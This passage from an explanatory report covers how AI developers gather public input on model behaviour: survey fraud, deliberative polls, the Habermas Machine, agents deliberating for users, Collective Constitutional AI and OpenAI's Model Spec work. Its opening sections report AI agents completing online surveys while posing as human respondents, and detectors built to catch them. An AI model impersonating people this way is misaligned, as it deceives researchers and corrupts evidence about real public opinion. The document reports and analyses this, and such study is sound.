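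Prolific funded this study and built its detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI in a trial and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood replied that outsiders cannot verify the claims, because Prolific has not let them examine the tool. Five kinds of agent completed the 125 surveys, so the trial does not show whether the detector would catch other kinds. Both studies found that the problem depends heavily on the platform, and that some platforms have few agents.

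People who get help from a chatbot are probably more common than agents acting alone, and harder to judge. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may only have been copying the question into a translator. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reached the less alarming conclusion in their title, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, but they add that such submissions are routinely approved.

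Part of their evidence came from 2,500 Prolific members, most of whom did not have to say directly whether they had used AI to help complete a study. In a list experiment, participants read several statements and report only how many are true of them. Researchers add the sensitive statement, here the one about using AI, to the list that a random half of participants see. If the average count were 0.2 higher in that half, to use an invented figure, about 20% of people would have done it. The statement covered any use of AI to help complete a study, at any time, including use that the study had allowed.

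Help from a chatbot need not be a problem in an open call. Someone who writes poorly in the language of the form may use one to express a real opinion clearly. It becomes a problem when the chatbot also supplies the opinion, because the company then collects reasons generated by the model under a person's name. If the company wants to know how people talk about political bias in their own words, even honest editing spoils the evidence. Some researchers have proposed using agents in deliberation to speak for people who have agreed to it, which raises separate questions.

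### What the defences cost

Checking for machine-written answers after they arrive requires nothing of respondents. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that text detectors readily catch simple uses of AI but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a whole respondent. Combining clues from behaviour across a questionnaire worked better.

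When few replies come from agents, even a good test can flag more people than agents. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 replies come from agents, and a test catches all of them but also fails 2.4% of people, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues. It would flag 1,000 agents and 2,376 people, so if the company threw out every flagged reply, 70% of those would be genuine. Asking people not to use AI is easier, but *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that such requests had less effect than the choice of platform. Some agents in the same experiments identified themselves as AI and declined to answer.

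Invitation codes can prevent fraud before anyone responds. If the company posts a single-use code to each randomly drawn address, a person would need to obtain many letters to answer many times. This stops mass fraud almost completely, but the company has to pay for postage and wait for replies. It also excludes everyone who did not get a letter, which defeats the purpose if the company wanted to give everyone a say.

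Identity checks keep the call open to anyone willing to be identified. CloudResearch, which runs a survey panel, requires participants to provide a government identity document and a matching selfie. Verasight's *Solving the "existential threat of large language models to online survey research"* (2025) describes checks on phone numbers, public records and location. These are the firms' accounts of their own products. An identity check limits each person to one account, but cannot establish whether that person, someone else or a machine wrote the answers. It also shuts out people without documents and puts off people who value their privacy. If an AI company checked identities on a form about political opinions, it would have a list of respondents' names and political views. An outside firm could do the checking and pass on only the result, but respondents would then have to trust that firm.

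Limiting how much respondents can earn removes much of the motive for fraud. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* describes a hypothetical fraudster who makes $30,000 a month by using five automated accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day for $1 per survey. A member of Pew's own panel takes fewer than two surveys a month at an average of $11 each, so the same fraud would earn about $22. An open call can pay nothing, but that leaves out people who would answer only for the money, who may be the ones with no strong feelings about AI. Withholding payment also does nothing about political motives like those behind the net neutrality comments.

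Duplicate-text analysis can find replies that share a source. A program lists every run of, say, five consecutive words in each reply, then divides the number of distinct runs two replies share by the number that appear in either. If two replies contain 50 distinct runs between them and share 40, they score 0.8 and probably started from the same template. The score doesn't show whether 20,000 people each sent that template or one person sent it 20,000 times. A low score is no longer strong evidence that replies have different sources, because a language model can word every reply differently. The company should use the analysis to sort replies, then check whether a cluster of similar replies came from real people before deleting any of them.

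Once the company has found a campaign, it can report the campaign's replies separately. In the earlier example, it would publish 52% for the first 100,000 replies and say that another 20,000 came through one group's appeal, along with the reasons those respondents gave. It would help to ask on the form whether an organisation had suggested replying. Some people would not admit it, though, and members who wrote their own comments could reasonably resent being counted as part of someone else's campaign. Asking for the organisation's name also slightly reduces anonymity, because it may reveal a respondent's politics.

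A random sample has several of these defences built in. People cannot enrol themselves, each invitation belongs to one household or person, and there are too few payments to support a business in fake responses. If researchers invite 5,000 of 260 million adults, a campaign group with 200,000 members can expect only about four invitations. People who are invited can still ask a chatbot what to write, as Pew acknowledges, but each of them can spoil only one response.

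## Convening a panel that learns and discusses before it answers

Even in a random sample free of bots and campaigns, many people are answering a question they have only just encountered. A deliberative panel gives its members time to study and debate the question before they answer. This takes each member hours, so panels are usually small.

### From the invitation to the final answer

Ideally, the organisers invite people drawn at random from the target population, as a pollster would. They choose the panel from those who accept and send the members a briefing with the relevant facts and the main arguments on each side. Members then discuss the question in small groups, where a moderator keeps order but offers no views. Each group agrees on questions to put to experts who disagree with one another, and the whole panel hears the answers.

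The two main kinds of panel end differently. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin introduced in the 1990s, members fill in the same questionnaire before and after the event, and nobody asks them to reach agreement. In a citizens' assembly, they usually write recommendations together. Assemblies typically have 50 to 200 members, according to Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, while in-person deliberative polls usually have 200 to 300.

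A deliberative poll is the better choice for a company that wants to know whether information changes people's opinions. An assembly is better for working out the wording of a rule. Its members might decide that an assistant should share its political opinions only if a user asks twice, an option that no questionnaire had offered. But a jointly written text may not show how many members disliked it.

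Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, also holds deliberative polls by video, with software in place of the moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. Groups ideally have 8 to 15 members. Anyone who wants to speak joins a visible queue and gets 45 seconds. The software privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, and the prompt may include an argument the group has barely discussed. The group moves to the next topic when more than half of those who answer a poll agree to move on. More than 30,000 people used the software between 2018 and 2025, including members of Taiwan's 2024 online assembly on AI.

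### Choosing among the people who accept

Self-selection is stronger for a panel than for a survey because a weekend of discussion takes more time and effort than a ten-minute questionnaire. Suppose a company invites 10,000 randomly chosen adults to discuss the running question, and 3,000 of them use AI regularly. If 210 of the regular users accept but only 90 of the other 7,000 people do, regular users will make up 70% of the volunteers. To build a panel of 60 that matches the country on regular AI use, the company would draw 18 of the 210 regular users and 42 of the 90 others. This corrects the balance between the two groups, but the 42 still come from the 1.3% of people in their group who were willing to take part.

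The quotas also give volunteers unequal chances of a place on this panel, 9% for regular users and 47% for everyone else. Some inequality is unavoidable when the volunteers don't resemble the country's population, but a careless selection method can add more.

Suppose 20 people volunteer for a two-person panel that must have one man and one woman, and one regular AI user and one other adult. Nine of the volunteers are men who regularly use AI, nine are women who don't, one is a woman who does and one is a man who doesn't. The organisers can pair any of the nine men who use AI with any of the nine women who don't, which gives 81 valid pairs. The only other valid pair is the woman who uses AI and the man who doesn't. If the organisers picked one of the 82 pairs at random, that woman would have a 1.2% chance of a place, compared with 11% for each of the men who use AI. If they instead gave her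 pair a 10% chance and split the remaining 90% equally among the other 81 pairs, all 20 volunteers would have a 10% chance.

Real panels have more quotas and far too many valid combinations to list. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, published in *Nature* in 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues present an algorithm that designs a lottery over panels that meet every quota. It sets the odds so that the volunteer least likely to be chosen has as high a chance as possible. This is fairer to the volunteers, but it can't make them resemble the people who declined.

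### Meta's forum on chatbots

Over a weekend in October 2023, Meta and the Stanford lab asked people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. Each country's participants deliberated as a separate group, so the event was in effect four deliberative polls. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

YouGov recruited from its opt-in panels rather than from a random sample. It interviewed 16,344 panel members, and 5,476 of them expressed interest in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer both questionnaires without seeing the briefing or attending. 1,545 people took part, or 39% of those invited and 9% of those interviewed.

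Chang and colleagues say that their weighted results apply to the general population of each country, which is a stronger claim than this recruitment supports. Less than a year after ChatGPT's release, 59.5% of the American participants had used it or something similar, and the weights did not adjust for AI use.

The table gives the share in favour of four proposals before and after the event. An asterisk means that the change in participants' average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, differed significantly from the change in the control group's.

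| A chatbot should ... | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| use past conversations even if the user is not told | 42% → 30%* | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38%* | 44% → 34%* |
| use past conversations if the user is told and can delete them | 77% → 83%* | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88%* | 67% → 78%* |
| be as humanlike as possible, if the user is told | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62%* | 47% → 52% |
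| rely mainly on sources from the user's national organisations | 67% → 69% | 42% → 51%* | 54% → 61% | 48% → 59% |

The last figure in the table shows why a control group matters. American support for relying on national sources rose by 11 points, but the average rating did not change significantly more than it did in the control group, which did not deliberate. Without that comparison, the organisers could have credited the whole increase to deliberation. Even where the event had a clear effect, it may explain only part of the change. The Americans' average rating for using past conversations without telling the user fell by 0.97 points. The reported difference between this change and the control group's was 0.595 points, so the control group's rating must also have fallen, by about 0.37 points.

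Some of the increases in support probably came from people who previously had no answer. Before the event, 10.6% of the Americans answered "don't know" when asked about a chatbot that would let users delete their past conversations, and afterwards 2.5% did. That 8-point fall is about three-quarters as large as the 11-point rise in support.

Most opinions changed little. Chang and colleagues compared the two groups on 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, only four of the 36 were significant. Chang and colleagues argue that the unchanged opinions are also findings, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments. A company should want to know which majority views remain so after a weekend of discussion.

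The control group also had weaknesses. Chang and colleagues do not say whether the organisers assigned people to it at random. Its members only had to complete a second questionnaire, and 74% did, while just 39% of the people invited to the event turned up and finished. The participants had therefore shown more commitment, and committed people may be more or less likely than others to change their minds. In Germany, the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. Gelauff and colleagues describe a better design, from a study by Sveinung Arnesen and others, in which both groups deliberated, but on different topics, so everyone in the comparison had agreed to deliberate and done so.

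Before the event, American chatbot users were about 20 points more likely than non-users to want humanlike chatbots. Gaps like this generally narrowed. The invented question about political opinions also starts with a 20-point gap, and if discussion closed it, the company would have less need to worry about whose views to count. Discussion might not close it, though. In Brazil, users and non-users moved further apart on whether chatbots should be able to give offensive replies when users know to expect them.

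### Forums with several companies

After another forum with Meta in October 2024, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought in more companies. In November 2025 it worked with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft on a deliberative poll about AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. The poll had 503 participants from the United States and India. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. They also preferred an agent that asks about cultural norms to one that makes assumptions.

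A company could make that preference for asking first a default. But the announcement gives no percentages, so readers cannot tell how large the majorities were or whether discussion had created them.

The lab also held a poll on AI regulation in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that the lab compared the participants with control groups. The poll was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, so the results have less bearing on how a chatbot should talk.

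### Reading the final percentages

Few panels are as large as Meta's. If 40% of a random panel of 60 say yes to the running question, the margin of error is about 12 points, giving a range of 28% to 52%. For a panel of 150, the margin is about 8 points. Both margins assume that everyone invited came.

They also assume that members answer independently, which stops being true once they talk. People in the same group hear the same arguments and the same persuasive neighbour, so their final answers tend to be alike. If groups have $m$ members and the correlation between the answers of two people in the same group is $r$, the design effect is

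$$1 + (m-1)\,r.$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.05, this gives 1.45, which increases the margin of error for a panel of 150 from 7.8 to 9.4 percentage points.

A panel measures change more precisely than it measures the level of support, because the same people answer twice. Say that 60 of the 150 members favour an opinionated assistant at the start. By the end 20 others have come round to it and 5 of the original 60 have turned against it, so support has risen from 40% to 50%. Leaving aside the similarity within groups, the margin of error on that 10-point change is

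$$\frac{1.96}{150}\sqrt{20 + 5 - \frac{(20-5)^2}{150}} \approx 0.063,$$

or 6.3 points. For two separate random samples of 150, it would be 11.2 points. The company could conclude that support had risen, though it would still need a control group to show that the event was the reason. It could not conclude that half the country would agree after similar discussions, let alone that half agrees now. The gap between panel members and everyone who has not heard the arguments is also the basis of Lafont's objection to letting panels decide.

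The members' reasons may be worth more to the company than the percentage, especially when several groups arrive at the same one independently.

### Who writes the briefing and who does the talking

Whoever writes the briefing can influence the result by leaving out an argument or presenting it badly. At Meta's forum, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in each of the four countries. A critic could suspect that Meta's sponsorship influenced their views, but many participants had also tried a chatbot for the first time between the two questionnaires and may have liked it. Among American participants, the share who had used one rose from 59.5% to 71.3%. The control-group comparison covered only the proposals, so it cannot separate these explanations.

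Other results make crude steering less likely. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by 12 points. Opposition to using past conversations without telling the user grew in every country, which a company that personalises its products is unlikely to have planned. An outside advisory committee had vetted Meta's briefing, and civil-society groups and academics vetted the briefing for the 2025 forum.

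Sponsors have more influence over the agenda. Meta chose the four countries for its forum. One guiding question listed in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* was where users see the most value in AI agents, which is useful to a product team but assumes that users see some value. A company could test how much its framing matters by giving a random half of the groups a briefing written by its critics. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the accusation that the company had steered participants would be much weaker.

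Confident speakers can also shape the outcome. Enríquez and colleagues point out that town halls favour people with time, confidence and rhetorical skill, and small groups could too. Speaking time is also limited. Gelauff and colleagues report that participants in Meta's forum spent an average of two hours in groups of about ten, which leaves each person at most 12 minutes to speak.

Stanford's software limits the length of each speaking turn, but people can rejoin the queue as often as they like. Its designers tried giving priority to people who had spoken less. This made participation slightly more equal, but they chose the ordinary queue because it was easier to see how it worked.

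A Finnish trial randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a moderator. Gelauff and colleagues, who built the platform, report that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three settings. A trial in Nepal had mostly the same result. These results suggest that software can do a moderator's job, but they are weak evidence about whether some participants dominate the discussion, because the same kinds of people could have dominated in every setting.

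If educated speakers had persuaded everyone else at Meta's forum, the least educated participants should have moved towards their views. In the United States, the two groups moved closer on whether chatbots should draw on local and national perspectives, but further apart on whether chatbots may be offensive. The least educated group had only about a dozen members, so neither shift is strong evidence. A better test would be to count who spoke and whose arguments others later repeated, which the platform's transcripts make possible.

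### The Habermas Machine

Fishkin describes a conflict between three aims: including as many people as possible, counting them equally, and having them think carefully. A mass vote can achieve the first two and a deliberative poll the last two. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to ease the conflict with the Habermas Machine, a language-model system that Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described in *Science* in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that people can reach mutual understanding by exchanging reasons.

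*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts from each member's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The system then uses the predicted rankings to run a simulated election under the Schulze method, a voting rule that can pick a winner even when majority preferences form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

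Members rank the best drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The system produces revised statements, and the group votes again. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes.

Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those written by human mediators, and their groups were less divided afterward. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that the simulated election contributed most to its success. They replicated the main findings with a demographically representative sample of the British public.

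The machine reads and combines opinions much faster than a person can, but its participants write to the software and never talk to one another. It also aims for agreement, which deliberative polls purposely do not seek. A divided group asked about political opinions might endorse a statement that assistants should be "balanced and helpful", which would not help the company choose a default.

### Agents that deliberate for people

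However fast the software is, people still need time to read, write and vote. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that limit with a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers, and then joins discussions on the user's behalf. Users can correct anything their agent has written. The site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations when Low and colleagues analysed it.

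The agents tended to sound alike. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical in meaning, opinions in the same discussion averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when the user had first given an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users were no more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an agent without specific instructions falls back on the language model's default opinions. A company that polled such agents might mostly collect those defaults.

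Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of combining opinions into a single statement. No method was best at producing both statements that the agents recognised as their own and statements that a policymaker could act on.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem at Google DeepMind. In all 1,000 trial discussions, agents representing simulated people agreed on a policy text at the earliest opportunity. The researchers therefore switched to a task with real conflict, in which the group had to divide a budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and ownership of personal data.

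They then recruited 746 people through Prolific. Each tried three ways of setting such a budget, in random order. In one, the person joined the discussion directly. In another, an AI agent interviewed the person and took part on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and decided the budget alone. In the direct discussion, the other four members were AI agents playing invented people.

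Participants rated speaking for themselves highest, at an average of 7.6 out of 10, followed by having an agent (6.9) and the single AI (6.1). Anthis and colleagues emphasise that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, but this is the most favourable of three measures. It comes from a questionnaire after each process, on which agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives $0.33/0.57 \approx 58\%$ on the final side-by-side comparison and $0.08/0.20 = 40\%$ on ratings given during the discussions. For the perceived fairness of the procedure, agents recovered 82% of the gap and did not differ significantly from direct discussion.

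People who already used AI and liked it were more satisfied with every process, so the general public might be less satisfied than Prolific's members. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among real people, but none of them had tried such a discussion in the study.

Enríquez and colleagues object to having machines deliberate for people, because benefits such as changing one's mind and understanding opponents require taking part. The DeepMind experiment offers some support for this. Participants' own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent had spoken for them. The difference is small, but both figures probably include people who just gave slightly different numbers the second time, so it is hard to tell how much either group had learned. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend agents as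 a supplement to human participation. They see the most promise in technical subjects that would take long training, and in decisions that depend on information a company can't share with the public.

Another problem was that the final budget depended partly on how the agents were instructed to behave. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the researchers varied the agents' behavior and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted. For example, someone who wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and got four equal shares would score 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money went elsewhere. Agents got results closer to what their person wanted if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Whether they argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

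Agents based on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those based on four competing models. If an AI company used such agents to settle its own behaviour document, it would have to decide which company's model represented each user. Users who knew to ask for a wordy, stubborn agent would also get more of what they wanted.

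## Turning public answers into rules, training data and tests

Before the public's answers can affect a model, developers have to decide which answers to use, write them as rules, and then train the model on the rules or test it against them. They use their own judgement at every step. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned one set of public answers into rules, trained a model on them, and recorded most of the choices they made.

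### A thousand Americans and a screening question

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which the researchers believe produced the first language model fine-tuned on principles gathered from the public. The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but the researchers could not match on race because they depended on the company's demographic data.

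They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, by asking whether they had read news articles about it or discussed it with family and friends. Pilots without this screen had produced poor data, even when the researchers tried to explain the subject first. They expected little bias, since a Pew survey had found in March 2023 that 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But that leaves 42% who had not. If the screen removed 42% of adults, and support for some principle was 10 points lower among them, the result would be

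$$0.42 \times 10 \approx 4 \text{ points}$$

too high for adults as a whole, however closely the remaining people matched the census. The sample was meant to speak for American adults, but the screen narrowed it to those who already knew something about AI.

Participants used a modified version of Polis, the statement-voting platform described earlier. The researchers told them in the instructions that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by the constitution Anthropic was already using. In pilots without seed statements, participants had often been confused and proposed things no chatbot rule could cover.

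Altogether the participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

### From 1,127 statements to 95 ideas

The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks, and statements they considered irrelevant or could not understand, which left 275 statements. Where they could, they rewrote statements instead of removing them. For example, they turned "Never sexually harass" into a full sentence about how the AI should treat users.

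One of the statements they rejected as irrelevant was that the AI should report illegal activity. Changing the constitution could not have enabled a chatbot to report anything, but a vote on the statement would have shown whether people wanted an assistant that informs on its users. That question has become practical now that AI agents can send emails.

The researchers ranked the remaining statements by Polis's cross-group score, which was high only if people in both opinion groups Polis had found tended to agree. They worked down the list until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they thought training was more likely to succeed with a document of similar length and density. They acknowledge that the cut-off had no "true" reference point.

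It fell at a score of 0.723, which two groups reach if about 85% of each agrees. The median score was 0.70, so the cut-off ran through the middle of the list, where small changes in a score decide whether a statement gets in. The scores were also imprecise. If all the votes went to the 275 surviving statements, each received about 139 on average. For a statement with 70 votes from each group and 85% agreement in both, the margin of error on the score is roughly

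$$1.96 \times 0.85 \times \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{70}} \approx 0.10.$$

A statement that scored 0.68 and was left out of the constitution could easily have swapped places with one that scored 0.76 if the researchers had recruited another thousand people in the same way.

Three researchers then merged statements that expressed similar ideas, so that an idea would not count for more just because several people had thought of it. Anthropic's constitution had no such restriction and used the word "harmless" six times. Finally, the researchers turned each statement into an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

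About half of the concepts in the finished public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. One of its principles was that responses should be as unbiased and objective as possible on any topic. That is a reason for an assistant not to volunteer political opinions, but it does not settle whether the assistant should give one to a user who asks.

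Huang and colleagues were encouraged by how little the participants disagreed. They measured polarisation on each statement as

$$1 - \left|\text{share agreeing} - \text{share disagreeing}\right|,$$

which is 1 when the two sides are equal and 0 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. The median was 0.25, the value for a statement with 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing. The researchers suggest that public participation could cross partisan lines. That may be too hopeful, because participants voted on each statement separately and never had to give up one good thing for another. The researchers recognise this problem, and say that they left trade-offs between principles to the model.

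### Two constitutions, two models

Anthropic trained the models with a method called Constitutional AI. In the first stage, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using the principles. In the second, the model produces pairs of answers to a prompt, and an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train another model to score answers, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. So even if people write every principle, they may have no control over how the AI judge applies them.

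One model learned from the public constitution and the other from Anthropic's. Everything else was the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds.

| | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions answered correctly (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics problems solved (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
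| Harm-related rating | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, which come from people choosing between two models' responses. Only the 22-point gap was statistically significant, and barely. The paper's text calls this rating harmlessness while its table calls it harmfulness, so a reader cannot be sure which model did better. Either way the difference was small. A lead of 22 points means winning about

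$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-22/400}} \approx 53\%$$

of comparisons.

The clearest result came from BBQ, a test of social bias that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it relies on a stereotype instead. The public model was less biased in all nine categories tested, such as age, religion and nationality. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said the experiment had led it to add a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution.

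Another test measured how closely each model's answers to survey questions resembled those of Americans with different politics. The public model resembled every group, from very liberal to very conservative, 2 to 3 points less than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. That result makes sense if the Americans whose preferences it was trained on wanted an assistant that keeps its opinions to itself. Using resemblance to public opinion as a measure of success would have penalized the public model for following its constitution.

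The public model addressed some controversial topics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists agree that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers chose prompts they expected the two models to answer differently, so such examples do not show how often the models differed in ordinary use.

### Did the sample make the difference?

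Huang and colleagues compared a constitution from the public with one from a company, but they did not compare two ways of choosing the members of the public who took part. Nobody knows whether a constitution written by a thousand people who answered an open call would have produced a noticeably different model.

The lower bias scores are also hard to attribute to the public's input, because the two constitutions differed in style as well as origin. Anthropic's staff might have got similar scores by rewriting their own principles in more positive language and removing the repetitions. With only one model trained on each constitution, another random seed might also have produced a different gap in scores.

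A direct test of sampling would need at least three constitutions. Researchers could recruit two random samples and hold one open call, use the same software, moderators and cut-off for each, and train a model on each result. If the open-call model differed from the other two by much more than they differed from each other, the recruitment method would probably have mattered. Training several models for each constitution would make the comparison stronger. The researchers would also need a direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution, which Huang and colleagues lacked and suggest developing. Participants could judge the models' responses, since they know what they meant by their contributions.

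### Ranking responses instead of writing rules

OpenAI's 2025 project started from examples of behaviour. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. The other 18 countries averaged about 37 people each, too few to say much about any one country.

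Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated the responses to reflect different views of the best answer. People who would never read a long behaviour document can rank responses, and they can see what a principle means in practice. But OpenAI picked the prompts, so participants could not raise a subject that it left out.

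To compare participants' rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret. If it counts pairs of responses, someone who ranked them at random would agree with the ranker half the time. It also measures agreement with a model's reading of the Spec, which OpenAI acknowledges was probably influenced by the model's earlier training on human preferences. The model might agree with people partly because it has learned what they like, even where the Spec is vague. Rankings by several people who know the Spec well, at least on a sample of prompts, would help to show how much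 of the agreement comes from the Spec and how much from that earlier training.

### What happened to the disagreements

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model then checked whether participants' explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. The researcher's method would not work with a million participants, because a researcher could not read all their explanations.

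Staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, planned product changes and risks that the participants had not considered. Public input was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy.

The results of that review are more informative than the 80%. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project, quotes one of the adopted changes, which clarified a rule without requiring OpenAI to give up a principle. The Spec had allowed general persuasive political content unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording made clear that this covers content for a broad audience on any political topic, including a particular politician or party. A user could therefore ask for a campaign speech addressed to the whole electorate.

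Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individualised political targeting. Its objection is reasonable, since participants judged each prompt in isolation, where a letter written for one voter looks harmless even though ten million such letters would not. But OpenAI did not then ask participants whether they still wanted tailored content after hearing about this risk, which a deliberative panel could have done.

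A third proposal, allowing erotica for consenting adults, had wide support and matched OpenAI's earlier intentions. OpenAI deferred it to do more research and product work on safeguards first. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) rightly concludes from the two cases that final authority stayed with the company. The public could change the text most easily where OpenAI already agreed with them.

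OpenAI revised the Spec on 12 September 2025, and in its *Model Release Notes* it credits the project with "several other improvements based on public input". Participants never saw the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised them as their own. OpenAI mentions no new public round in its notes on later revisions, including its note on the October 2026 revision, which is reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

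OpenAI can also check whether the model follows a rule. In March 2026 it published a set of test scenarios meant to cover as many of the Spec's claims as possible, with a few examples each. The company can test a change that came from the public in the same way as any other, and if the model fails, the company knows to look at the training before it reconsiders the wording.

### Turning people's reasons into tests

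*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same participants' answers to build tests directly. For each prompt, participants had also rated six criteria for a good response, from −10 (something to avoid) to 10 (something to do), and could add their own. The researchers then used language models to remove unusable criteria, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side", which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

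One prompt, close to the running example, asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants who rated the idea of a clear, one-sided stance wanted the model to avoid it. They wanted arguments for and against, with evidence from trials. One participant wrote that the response should stay neutral unless the evidence was overwhelming. A yes-or-no question about political opinions would not have recorded that exception.

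To score a response, the researchers add up the weights of all the criteria it meets and divide by the highest achievable score. Each criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants did not see criteria that others had written, so those had only one rating each. Suppose one person writes a criterion and rates it 10, while 16 people give another criterion an average of 5. Their weights are

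$$10 \times 1^{1/4} = 10 \quad\text{and}\quad 5 \times 16^{1/4} = 10.$$

One enthusiast counts as much as 16 people with a milder preference. Adding the ratings would have given the second criterion eight times the weight of the first, while using the average alone would have given it half the weight. Hitzig and colleagues say there is no single correct way to combine preferences, and they released the ratings so that others could try alternatives.

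They also made a shorter version, which keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. It is easier to use, but it hides disagreements. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included one request to assess how polygyny affects gender equality and another to cover only the economic advantages, leaving out moral commentary unless asked. The short version kept the first and dropped the second. The researchers say this version often reflects the dominant views in their sample.

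In a validation study, 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, ranked new responses to 140 of the prompts. When the scores for two responses differed, a typical person preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the order of the crowd's combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. A crowd is easier to predict than a person because averaging many rankings partly cancels out individual quirks. A company that reported only the 75% figure would overstate how well its test captures what each user wants.

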